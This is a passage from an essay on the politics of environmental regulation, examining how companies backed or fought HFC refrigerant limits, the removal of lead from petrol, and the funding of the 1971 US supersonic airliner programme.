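In 2006 the European Union adopted a directive requiring all new cars to use a refrigerant with a global warming potential (GWP) below 150 from 2017. The directive did not prescribe a chemical, and carbon dioxide, with a GWP of 1, would have met the limit. But nearly all carmakers chose HFO-1234yf, on which Honeywell had begun filing patents in October 2002, and by September 2016 they had built about 10 million cars with it. Daimler and Audi announced that they would use carbon dioxide in some of their larger models.

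The limit divided the chemical companies. Honeywell and DuPont had agreed in 2010 to develop and produce HFO-1234yf together. Arkema, formerly Atochem, which had opposed the Montreal Protocol, complained to the European Commission, as did Mexichem, which had bought ICI's refrigerant business. Cooling Post reports that the Commission opened proceedings in 2011 and told the two American companies in 2014 that their cooperation might have limited the gas's availability and technical development. Honeywell (2014) replied that sharing "expensive and risky development" had enabled the companies to meet the EU's deadline. Competition Policy International reported that Arkema then filed another complaint, asking for a fair licence to Honeywell's patents on what it called the only refrigerant that met the EU standard. The Commission eventually closed the original case without finding against Honeywell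 or DuPont.

In October 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which extended the restriction to other uses and other countries. Rich countries agreed to cut their production and use of HFCs by 85 per cent by the mid-2030s, and poorer countries got a timetable running into the 2040s. Countries that do not comply risk losing access to members' markets, as under the original treaty. More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment. *Status of Patents and Legal Challenges* (Taddonio, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that several developing countries worried that patents would make the change more expensive or put their own manufacturers at a disadvantage. Rich countries were also concerned, because they contribute to the Multilateral Fund, which would have to cover the patent costs.

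In the United States, the EPA first tried to limit HFCs under the Clean Air Act, but in 2017 a federal court ruled that it could not. Mexichem and Arkema had brought the case, and Honeywell and Chemours had sided with the EPA. Thirteen states then passed HFC laws between 2018 and 2020. Companies that sold nationally might face many different rules, so even firms without patents had a reason to want a single federal law. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in 2020, and President Trump signed it. The Act requires the EPA to reduce the supply of HFCs in steps and allows it to restrict their use in particular kinds of new equipment. It also prevented states from adopting further rules for five years.

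The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council supported both the AIM Act and the Kigali Amendment, according to Castanet's *Trump administration moves to loosen restrictions it once supported*. So did Chemours. Their case was partly commercial. At a ratification hearing, a witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the amendment would extend "the commercial advantages of the AIM Act" to American products in export markets. The Senate approved the amendment by a wide margin in 2022. It helped that companies making the new refrigerants and equipment had factories in many states, so members of both parties had constituents who would gain.

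Some companies kept fighting the details in court, such as tracking codes meant to stop smuggling and the method of dividing up the HFC quota. They mostly lost, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's implementation of the Act (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

The AIM Act has been good for Chemours's refrigerant business. Refindustry's *Chemours posts 2025 loss; Opteon refrigerants sales rise 56%* (2026) reports that sales of Opteon, the company's low-warming range, reached $1,264 million in 2025, while sales of its older Freon range fell by 30 per cent to $428 million. Together they made up nearly 30 per cent of Chemours's revenue, a far larger share than CFCs had been of DuPont's, so Chemours has much more to lose if a government drops the restrictions.

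### A worked example: a quota and a patent

Suppose two firms each sell 50 million kilograms of an HFC a year at $7 a kilogram. The HFC costs $6 a kilogram to make, so each firm earns $50 million a year. One of them also holds the patent on an HFO that costs $26 a kilogram to make, the middle of Sherry and colleagues' range. As long as the HFC sells for $7, nobody buys the HFO and the patent earns nothing.

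The government now cuts the supply of HFC by 80 per cent, gives each firm a free quota of 10 million kilograms, and reserves the remaining supply for existing equipment. The price of HFC rises to $10. New equipment needs 80 million kilograms of HFO, which the patent holder sells for $40.

| | No rule | Quota, with patent | Quota, after patent expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC sold (million kg) and price | 100 at $7 | 20 at $10 | 20 at $10 |
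| HFO sold (million kg) and price | None | 80 at $40 | 80 at $26 |
| Patent holder's profit | $50 million | $1,160 million | $40 million |
| Rival's profit | $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Users' spending on refrigerant | $700 million | $3,400 million | $2,280 million |
| Warming if all the gas leaks (CO2 equivalent) | 130 million tonnes | 26 million tonnes | 26 million tonnes |

The patent holder would support this rule even if no other restriction were likely. The rival loses $10 million under it. To enter the market for new equipment, the rival would need a licence, and if the holder charges $10 a kilogram, the rival's cost is $36 a kilogram against the holder's $26. This is raising rivals' costs, although here the holder's advantage comes from its patent and not from its size. The rival might still accept the rule if it feared something worse, such as a patchwork of state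 laws that would reduce its profit to $20 million. By the formula from the first section, it should accept if it thinks the chance of those laws is more than one in three.

The environment also gains, because warming falls by 80 per cent. Users pay $2,700 million more, or about $26 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. The patent holder's profit on the HFO makes up $1,120 million of that increase. When the patent expires and competition brings the price down to cost, users pay about $15 for each tonne avoided.

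The result depends on reserving HFC for existing equipment. Otherwise, buyers of new equipment would compete for the remaining 20 million kilograms and could push the price of HFC towards $40. Each firm would then earn up to $340 million on its free quota, so even the rival would want the rule. Such profits are one reason companies fight over how governments share out quotas.

### Prices, patents and what HFOs leave behind

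Opponents of the AIM Act in industry and think tanks blame it for much of the rise in the price of cooling equipment. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* accepts that the law probably contributed, but also points to tariffs on steel and aluminium, shortages of parts and skilled workers, and larger homes. As with CFCs, the refrigerant costs little compared with the equipment. Booten and colleagues expect blends of HFC and HFO to add only about 0.25 per cent to the price of a system in the long run. Owners who need repairs are worse off. In 2017 garages were paying $250 to $350 a kilogram for HFO-1234yf.

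The objection to the patents is stronger, because some of them failed when challenged. By August 2021 European authorities had revoked seven of the eight patents that Taddonio and colleagues found on using the gas in cars. In the United States competitors had challenged five of Honeywell's patents, and only one still had its claims in force. Patents remained in China, where most new cars still used HFC-134a. Taddonio and colleagues estimate that replacing it in Chinese-made cars could eliminate a fifth of the world's HFC-134a emissions. If patents are delaying that change, they are harming the climate as well as making the gas more expensive. China's Supreme People's Court has since upheld one of Honeywell's patents against a challenge from Arkema. In 2026, after the European Patent Office upheld a patent on making the gas, Chemours said that its intellectual property extended into the mid-2030s.

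Critics also object to the trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) that forms when HFO-1234yf breaks down in the air. *Follow the Science on HFOs and TFA* (2022) warns that TFA falls in rain and builds up in water because nothing breaks it down further. Both substances count as PFAS, or "forever chemicals", under the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Persistence alone does not show how much harm TFA does at the levels people are exposed to, but it would make any mistake about its safety hard to reverse.

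S&P Global Mobility (2026) reports that carmakers are looking for alternatives to HFO-1234yf, and that competing suppliers are offering new blends, two of them free of PFAS. If regulators restrict PFAS in refrigerants, Honeywell's successor and Chemours could be defending an old product against rivals who want a stricter rule. Ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide are not PFAS, and nobody can patent them as substances, although propane burns and ammonia is toxic. By 2020 more than 26,000 European supermarkets had moved away from HFCs, compared with 600 in the United States.

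A rule that enriches a firm can still protect the public, so these objections do not show that restricting HFCs was a mistake. The same is true of licensing rules that AI companies support. It is more useful to ask whether the public could have had the same benefit for less money. Governments can require patent holders to grant licences, and they can set limits that unpatented gases also meet, as the EU did. Honeywell could answer that nobody would have developed the gas in time without the prospect of profit. Environmental groups have sometimes taken the companies' side. When the EPA exempted imported components from part of its 2023 rule, Chemours and the equipment makers' association asked it to close the gap, and NRDC's *EPA Undermines the HFC Phasedown* backed them.

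### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the EPA announced it would reconsider the 2023 rule, which limited the global warming potential of refrigerants in new equipment. EPA's *Reconsideration of the AIM Act Technology Transitions Provisions* (2025) put the cost of compliance for the affected industries at about $31 million a year. In August EPA head Lee Zeldin and Vice President Vance visited Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, and Zeldin said the administration was "heeding the call" of the company. Food retailers had also asked for relief, and the semiconductor industry's trade association had challenged the rule in court, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026).

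The EPA published its final changes on 26 May 2026. The 2023 rule would have limited new supermarket systems to refrigerants with a GWP below 150 or 300, depending on the system, from 2026 or 2027. They may now use refrigerants with a GWP of up to 1,400 until 2032. Cold-storage warehouses have an interim limit of 700, and chip makers have until 2030 to change their chillers. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) calls the AIM Act "inherently inflationary" and estimates that the changes will save equipment owners $976 million by 2050. The estimate leaves out the losses of manufacturers that had already invested in the new equipment and the effect of higher demand on the price of HFCs.

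The EPA did not change the cuts in HFC supply, which Congress had written into law. The United States was still a party to the Kigali Amendment as of April 2026, although Congress had stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund. The EPA had therefore allowed more new equipment to use a gas that would become scarcer every few years, much like the last case in the worked example. Contractors who install the equipment say the EPA predicts in its own analysis that refrigerant prices will rise 12 to 24 per cent by 2029.

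Much of the industry defended the original deadlines. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) quotes John Hurst of the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, who said that the delay would reward foreign companies that had not invested and punish those that had. The alliance, under an earlier name, once resisted limits on CFCs. Hillphoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration for supermarkets, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia to prepare for the deadlines. The heating and cooling company Lennox said that it had millions of dollars tied up in raw materials. Solstice asked for shorter extensions.

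Unlike most oil companies, which had backed the repeal of the methane rules, many makers of refrigerants and cooling equipment turned down a friendly administration's offer of relief. They had invested in the substitute and would have had to write that investment off if they went back to the old product. Their customers had not made that investment, and supermarkets wanted the delay.

Three associations of distributors and contractors sued the EPA in June, and state attorneys general and the NRDC followed (Gray 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). Alta also sued, because it thought the EPA had not gone far enough, according to McKenna (2026), *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*. HARDI (2026), the association of wholesalers that led the June lawsuit, did not support every part of the original rule. It objected to the extra time for supermarkets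 and cold stores, but welcomed the EPA's decision to let HARDI's members keep selling home air conditioners that use the older refrigerant, provided they were made or imported before 2025.

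## Leaded petrol: carmakers against the makers of the additive

Leaded petrol divided two industries that had created it together, whereas the HFC deadlines divided equipment makers from their customers. Carmakers came to need petrol without lead, while the makers of the lead additive fought to keep it on sale.

An engine knocks when the mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder ignites too early. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking. Engines designed for high-octane fuel can compress the mixture harder and get more power from it. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later worked on CFCs, was working at General Motors when he found that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. Refiners could then raise the octane of cheap petrol by adding a few grams of lead to each gallon. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now ExxonMobil, formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to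 sell the additive, and DuPont manufactured it, as Kovarik recounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. The du Pont family controlled more than a third of General Motors' shares at the time.

Lead was not the only way to stop knock. Two months before he discovered that lead worked, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages". Yet in 1925 he told another meeting that lead was the only material available. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the choice to lead's low cost and people's ignorance of its dangers. The cost is a good reason, but the companies knew about the dangers.

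### Forty years of company science

In October 1924 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey went violently insane, and seven of them died. *Ethyl lead gas history* counts ten more deaths at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. The Surgeon General held a hearing in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had just warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. In 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat. The Surgeon General's committee had asked for further studies, but the government did not pay for them.

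General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to found a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati under Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's chief medical consultant from 1925 to 1958. Kehoe held that lead occurred naturally in the body and that the levels he measured were normal. But the people he used for comparison had already absorbed a good deal of lead, so those with more exposure did not look unusual. He told Congress that he had looked for harm to the general public for thirty years and found none. Type Investigations (2000), a campaigning history of the business, calls the companies' position the "Kehoe rule", under which the product stayed on sale until somebody else proved it dangerous, while the companies funded nearly all the research that might have done so.

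In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people in industrial countries carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors. Representatives of Ethyl visited him and, by his account, tried to "buy me out" with research money.

### General Motors changes sides

By then General Motors no longer owned any of Ethyl. In 1962 it and Standard Oil had sold the company to Albemarle Paper, a Virginia firm one-eighteenth of Ethyl's size, which borrowed $200 million for the purchase. Their reasons for selling are unclear. The patents on the additive had expired in 1947, Ethyl's profits had been flat, and the government was forcing the du Pont family to sell its General Motors shares. Type Investigations suggests that General Motors may also have expected trouble, but has no evidence for this.

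On 14 January 1970 Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, told the Society of Automotive Engineers that the company would meet upcoming clean-air rules with catalytic converters, beginning in 1974. A converter uses platinum to break down pollutants in the exhaust. Lead coats the platinum, so a converter lasted only a few thousand miles on leaded petrol.

Cole gave his speech eleven months before Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which is usually said to have forced carmakers to adopt the converter. California had already set strict limits for 1974, and carmakers expected federal ones. The Act then made the change compulsory across the country, requiring a 90 per cent cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 1975. A General Motors engineer who worked on the problem told EPOnline, in *Converting the masses* (1999), that "we didn't know how to do it".

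General Motors did not welcome the Act. In September 1970 Cole wrote to its sponsor, Senator Muskie, that the company did not have the technology to meet the deadline, and that cutting particulates would "depend absolutely on the availability of unleaded fuel" (reprinted in the Congressional Record, *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970*, 1970). The company was resisting limits on its own product while asking for limits on other companies' products. It was not much concerned with public health either. In an advertisement's glossary of pollution terms, General Motors (1970) wrote that lead's main fault was that it "fouls pollution control devices".

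In the formula's terms, emission limits had changed what General Motors could expect if lead was not restricted. The company would now struggle to sell cars if petrol stayed leaded, so it gained from restriction and needed no further threat. It would probably have made the same choice if it had still owned half of Ethyl, because Ethyl sold about $200 million of additives a year, and half of that was little compared with the car business. Since General Motors had sold its share, it lost nothing. Ethyl's authorised biographer wrote: "Here was General Motors, which had fathered the additive, calling for its demise!"

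Carmakers and refiners then argued over who should pay. Carmakers did not want to build cars for a fuel that few garages sold, and refiners did not want to make fuel for cars that did not exist. The two industries could not easily settle this between themselves. The carmakers had recently ended an antitrust case by agreeing not to exchange information about smog controls, according to a Business Week report of February 1970, *Who foots the tab for lead-free gas?*

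A quick ban suited the carmakers. If California removed all lead by 1974, over a third of its cars would still need high-octane fuel, and refiners would have to make it without lead. Carmakers could then keep building high-compression engines. If the change were slow, refiners could sell a low-octane unleaded petrol and leave the carmakers to redesign their engines for it. Henry Ford II wrote to the chairmen of 19 oil companies to ask how soon they could take the lead out of premium petrol. The oil industry put the cost of new refining equipment at $4.2 billion. The president of Universal Oil Products called such figures self-serving, though his own company hoped to sell both the refining technology and the catalytic converters.

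### The additive makers in court

Ethyl and DuPont together held about 80 per cent of the market for lead additives. Ethyl earned about 40 per cent of its revenue from them, a far larger share than DuPont earned from CFCs. Ethyl's engineers offered carmakers another way to meet the Californian limits, a "lean reactor" car that burned a thinner mixture of fuel and completed the burning in the exhaust. Ethyl said that this would add less than $200 to the price of a car. The car needed no converter, so leaded petrol could have stayed on sale.

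The EPA wrote two rules. The carmakers needed the first, which required garages to sell unleaded petrol for cars with converters. The EPA also made carmakers fit those cars with fuel inlets that only unleaded nozzles would enter. The second rule, issued in December 1973 to protect health, limited the average lead content of all petrol and would bring it down to 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting it as newly hired officials in their first jobs. The industry argued that the health rule was unnecessary because old cars would disappear anyway. Bridbord and Hanson answer that the rule would cut lead sooner than the replacement of old cars could, and that children were swallowing dirt and dust contaminated by exhausts. The rule also guarded against the chance that carmakers would find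 an engine that could meet the emission limits on leaded petrol, and Ethyl was promoting such an engine.

Bridbord and Hanson were interested parties, but their account shows how the companies worked. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Ethyl's lawyers questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. An industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential mineral.

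Ethyl, DuPont, two other producers and a refiners' association sued. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm, and a panel of three judges agreed. In March 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the full appeals court overturned the panel's decision and held that a significant risk was enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) notes that the vote was close and the judges deeply divided. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The companies largely lost the advantage that Kehoe's argument had given them, because the government no longer had to wait for proof.

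The additive makers never accepted the restriction in the sense used here. An Ethyl executive called the proceedings "the worst example of fanaticism since the New England witch hunts". When the Reagan administration offered relief in 1982, DuPont formally asked the EPA to rescind all its lead rules. Four years later DuPont supported limits on CFCs, but it expected to sell the replacements. With lead, it stood to lose additive sales and also to face competition for aromatics, the oil products from which it made plastics, because refiners who gave up the additive would need them too.

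### Lead credits and the refiners

Refiners did not make the additive, but it saved them money, and most of them had opposed the rules. In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the limits that was widely expected to weaken them, but the EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, gives two reasons why many refiners turned against deregulation just as they were about to get it: the public firmly opposed it, and refiners who had already invested in making unleaded octane did not want competitors to avoid the expense. Small refineries, which lacked the equipment, had been allowed looser limits since 1979. Several large companies realised that they would benefit from keeping the rules and ending the exemptions, which would raise their rivals' costs. American refrigeration companies had much the same motive when they defended the HFC deadlines.

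The EPA reconciled the two groups by letting refiners trade. From late 1982 each refiner had an allowance of 1.1 grams of lead for every gallon of leaded petrol it made. If it used less over a quarter, it could sell the difference to a refiner that had used more. In this invented example, two refiners meet the limit together although one of them breaks it alone:

| | Large refiner | Small refiner |
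|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol made (million gallons) | 100 | 50 |
| Lead allowed at 1.1 grams a gallon (million grams) | 110 | 55 |
| Lead used (million grams) | 90 | 75 |
| Credits (million grams) | 20 to sell | 20 to buy |

At the early price of less than a cent a gram, the small refiner would pay under $200,000 for its credits and could put off buying new equipment.

In 1985 the EPA also let refiners save, or "bank", credits for later. The limit was about to fall to 0.1 grams of lead a gallon in 1986. A refiner that made 100 million gallons with 0.3 grams in each, when the limit was 0.5, could bank 20 million grams. If it made the same amount the next year, its allowance would be only 10 million grams, but the banked credits would let it stay at 0.3 grams a gallon. Refiners could use or buy banked credits until the end of 1987. They earned no credits for going below 0.1 grams, because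 the EPA believed that older engines needed that much lead.

Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the EPA had forecast. The agency had expected banking to save up to $226 million, so the actual saving was probably higher. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the whole programme saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform limit, but nobody can calculate the exact amount because the EPA did not collect full price records. By 1987 refiners were using traded credits for more than half of their lead, and the credits moved mostly from large refiners to small ones.

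Trading also caused problems. Hundreds of service stations found that they could mix alcohol into leaded petrol, count as refiners, and sell the resulting credits. Their reports were full of errors, and the EPA had trouble catching false credits before somebody resold them.

By the time of the 1985 rules, most refiners accepted the reasons for removing lead, though some disliked the timetable. Only small refineries and the additive makers still objected. The EPA estimated that the limit of 0.1 grams would cost $608 million in 1986. It put the benefits for children's health, air quality, car maintenance and fuel economy at about $1.9 billion, and expected a further $5 billion a year from lower blood pressure in adults. The United States banned lead in petrol for cars in 1996, when almost none remained.

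### Less lead in petrol and in children

The lead that American refiners put into petrol fell by 73 per cent between 1975 and 1984. In 1978 the average child aged one to five had 15 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood, and by 1991 the average was 3.6. The share of children above 10 micrograms, then the official level of concern, fell from 88 per cent to 9 per cent. Bridbord and Hanson put the fall in that share at 98 per cent by 1999–2002. Public agencies were also acting against lead paint in those years, so the cut in petrol lead does not explain all of the improvement. But blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, when lead use in petrol halved, and that evidence did much to defeat the attempt to relax the rules.

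The carmakers' need for unleaded fuel probably did more to reduce lead use than the health limits on refiners. Newell and Rogers report that those limits account for about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that had converters. The limits mainly made the reduction happen sooner. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that new cars alone would not have reached until about 1987.

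### An ingredient, with the fuel left on sale

Governments restricted an ingredient of petrol and left petrol itself on sale. Refiners replaced the lost octane by processing oil further and by using other additives. The EPA calculated that unleaded petrol cost less than two cents a gallon more to make, although garages charged about seven cents more for it. Some drivers ruined their cars' converters by filling up with leaded petrol, which was one of the EPA's reasons for the deep cut in lead in 1985.

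Restricting only lead also reduced opposition, because a rule against petrol would have united carmakers, refiners and drivers, while the rule against lead threatened to eliminate the product of only a few companies. Petrol stayed on sale, and so did its other harms, apart from those the converter dealt with. The rules also did not specify a replacement for lead. Some refiners used more benzene, which causes cancer, and others used MTBE, an additive that contaminated groundwater and that California later outlawed. Ethyl's British competitor, Associated Octel, cited benzene when it argued for keeping lead.

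### Exports to poorer countries

In the second half of 1979 Ethyl sold more lead additive abroad than at home for the first time. As other producers left the market, the remaining ones raised their prices. Octel told American regulators that between 1989 and 1995 higher prices had largely made up for falling demand, since refiners without modern equipment had no cheap alternative. Great Lakes Chemical, which also fought the restriction of methyl bromide, owned Octel in those years. In 1995 lead additives brought in 26 per cent of Ethyl's revenue and 74 per cent of its profit. Ethyl used the money to buy other businesses in preparation for the end of lead, which it was still trying to delay.

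In 1996 about 93 per cent of the petrol sold in Africa and 94 per cent of that sold in the Middle East contained lead. Uganda had raised its limit on lead from 0.58 to 0.84 grams a litre, and India had more than doubled its limit during the 1970s and 1980s. Carmakers had done the most to defeat the additive makers in the United States, but in countries without emission limits they had no reason to fit catalytic converters and so did not oppose the additive. Without converters on the road, refiners had no reason to invest in unleaded petrol either.

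The additive makers told their remaining customers not to hurry. When the World Bank called in 1996 for a worldwide phase-out within five years, the industry preferred twenty years or more. An Ethyl executive said some countries needed sewers more than unleaded petrol. New Zealand, though richer, also took more than two decades to phase out leaded petrol. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, found that this was partly because Octel lobbied successfully and partly because the government did not take a precautionary approach to risk.

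Octel's managers admitted privately around 2000 that they might still be selling the additive in 2020. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

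## The American supersonic airliner, 1971: a programme that lost its public money

Congress stopped the US supersonic airliner in 1971 by refusing to keep funding it, whereas American officials removed lead from petrol through regulations that they defended in court. No law prevented Boeing from finishing the aircraft with its own money, but it did not try.

### A public programme with private builders

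President Kennedy announced the supersonic transport, or SST, on 5 June 1963. The day before, Pan American World Airways had taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. Kennedy wanted an aircraft better than Concorde. The government would spend no more than $750 million, and the manufacturers would bear a quarter of the development cost, which they thought was too much. According to *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), two presidential advisers sympathised, and the Johnson administration cut the companies' share to a tenth.

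The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated civil flying, also ran the programme. On 31 December 1966 it chose Boeing to build two prototypes and General Electric to build their engines. Boeing had won with a wing that would pivot in flight, spreading wide for take-off and folding back at high speed. That wing proved too heavy, so Boeing replaced it with a fixed one. The aircraft was designed to carry 298 passengers at about 1,800 miles an hour. By 1969 its design weight was 750,000 pounds, more than twice what Kennedy had proposed.

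By early 1971 the programme had cost nearly $1 billion, and neither prototype had flown. According to HistoryNet, 26 airlines had reserved 122 aircraft.

### What the beneficiaries stood to lose

Boeing badly needed the work. Its Seattle workforce had fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 at the end of 1970, mainly because airlines could not afford its other jets. About 4,800 jobs in Seattle then depended on the SST. General Electric stood to lose another 1,600 jobs.

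The unions expected many more jobs once Boeing began full production. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, was the first witness to support the aircraft at Senate hearings in March 1971. A joint campaign by unions and industry bought full-page newspaper advertisements that promised 150,000 jobs. The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief estimated that the programme would create fewer than 3,000 jobs in the near future and would take 10 to 15 years to create 200,000.

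The Nixon administration was concerned about national prestige and trade. Treasury Secretary John Connally told the Senate that the aircraft could improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years. But in May 1970 Paul Volcker, an under-secretary in the same department, had written that the aircraft would worsen the balance of payments unless a viable foreign rival appeared. Critics pointed out that the official figures omitted the money Americans would spend abroad when faster flights took them there.

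Nixon commissioned two reviews of the programme in 1969. Panels of officials from across the government reported serious doubts about the aircraft's economics and noise, and a group of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, and his administration kept Garwin's report secret until August 1971, after the programme had ended. When Interior Secretary Walter Hickel sent the White House his views in 1970, officials returned the letter with the paragraphs on trade and private finance marked for deletion, and he removed them.

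### The boom and the campaigners

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, over a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure it by the sudden rise in air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot (psf).

In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot (psf). Residents made more than 15,000 complaints and almost 5,000 damage claims, though 73 per cent of those polled at the end thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. The airliner's booms would have been stronger. After Boeing enlarged the design, engineers expected about 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration, according to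 *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the dispute that sides with the critics.

In March 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Scattered victims of a hazard usually lack an organiser like Shurcliff, who ran the league from his home in the evenings and addressed newsletters to some 4,000 members with a machine he had built in his attic. He sent newspapers maps of the areas where people would hear regular booms, and his handbook on the subject sold more than 100,000 copies.

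Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the sonic boom was the key to the opposition's victory. The boom certainly drew the first opponents. But in April 1970, before the decisive votes, the FAA announced that it would prohibit civil supersonic flight over the United States. After that, the boom mattered mostly because the ban would leave the aircraft with fewer routes and airlines with less reason to buy it.

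In 1970 Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the programme's problems inside the Transportation Department, brought the campaigners together in the Coalition Against the SST. Its main ally in the Senate was William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who had been trying to cut the programme's funding since 1963. The Coalition helped persuade fifteen economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the aircraft. The programme's benefits were easy to see because they went to particular factories, while its cost was scattered among taxpayers. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress maps of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew a rival map showing that taxpayers in all but a few states would pay more than their states received.

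### Fears for the upper atmosphere

The SST would fly in the stratosphere, where air mixes slowly and exhaust can remain for years. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee at hearings led by Proxmire. He said that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the stratosphere's water content by 50 to 100 per cent over some years, and that the water would destroy some ozone. The atmospheric physicist James McDonald later told a House committee that the loss could cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

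Other scientists were less worried. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research said that anyone who moved from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, would lose about as much ozone protection as a fleet of SSTs was likely to destroy. He added that 10,000 cases meant one American in 20,000. Scientists at a 1970 study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted that the ozone loss would be large, but wanted measurements before anyone relied on that.

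The most serious warning came from Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, who predicted that 500 aircraft would halve the ozone layer within a year. Bell cites a newspaper report of this prediction from 30 May 1971, after the Senate had refused to revive the programme. Within a few years scientists thought that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust might do much more damage than Congress had heard, and water vapour perhaps less. Congress therefore stopped the aircraft on weaker evidence than governments later had against CFCs, and partly on the wrong chemistry. It could do so easily because it only had to withhold money, not prove harm in court.

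### The votes of 1970 and 1971

| Date | Chamber | Question | For the aircraft | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Remove the $290 million requested for the year | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Remove further funding | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore $134 million | 46 | 51 |
| 12 May 1971 | House | Use money meant for closing the programme to continue it | 201 | 195 |
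| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Remove that money | 37 | 58 |

Accounts of the House vote in March differ because members voted twice that day on the same amendment. *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*, a page in Voteview's roll-call database, lists the first vote as 217 to 204, though newspapers printed 218 for the majority. The second vote, which confirmed the decision, was 215 to 204.

The December vote did not end the programme, because the House still wanted the aircraft and the money was part of a bill that funded the whole Transportation Department. Opponents in the Senate blocked the bill until the two houses agreed to fund the SST only until the end of March and then vote on it separately. Because of the separate vote, supporters could no longer threaten to leave the department without funds.

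Many members had changed sides. Senate opposition to the money grew from 22 members in December 1969, 5 of them Republicans, to 52 a year later, 18 of them Republicans. In the House, 56 new members had arrived after the November elections. Under a new rule, the House also recorded how each member voted on amendments, where previously clerks had often only counted the votes. Members could no longer quietly support the SST while appearing neutral at home. Nixon lost the March vote despite telephoning undecided congressmen beforehand, as The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* reported.

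In May the administration tried again to fund the aircraft. Congress was considering a bill that included money to close the programme down, and Representative Edward Boland proposed spending that money on construction instead. Several members who had voted against the aircraft now supported it, including John Myers of Indiana, who cited competition from Concorde. The House approved Boland's proposal by six votes, but the Senate rejected it a week later.

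The programme needed new money every year, so its opponents could stop it by winning a vote in either house. If Congress had been voting on a ban on the aircraft, the House's vote in May would have been enough to block it. Nixon could also have vetoed a ban, but he could not spend money that Congress had not approved.

### Environment or economics?

In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires about the SST to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress. He received 114 usable answers, about twenty of them from members who had switched from support to opposition. More of those members gave economic reasons than environmental ones. Some, like the House Republican whip John Rhodes, still hoped the country would one day build a supersonic airliner. Senator Robert Packwood of Oregon preferred to spend the money on mass transit, such as a fast train in his state. Many consistent supporters, by contrast,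 blamed environmentalists for their defeat.

Bell concludes that neither group of opponents could have won alone. *The Supersonic Transport* reaches a similar conclusion, that environmental fears made the aircraft a national issue but Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. However, members were explaining their votes three years later, and those who had lost may have found it more comfortable to blame campaigners than the aircraft.

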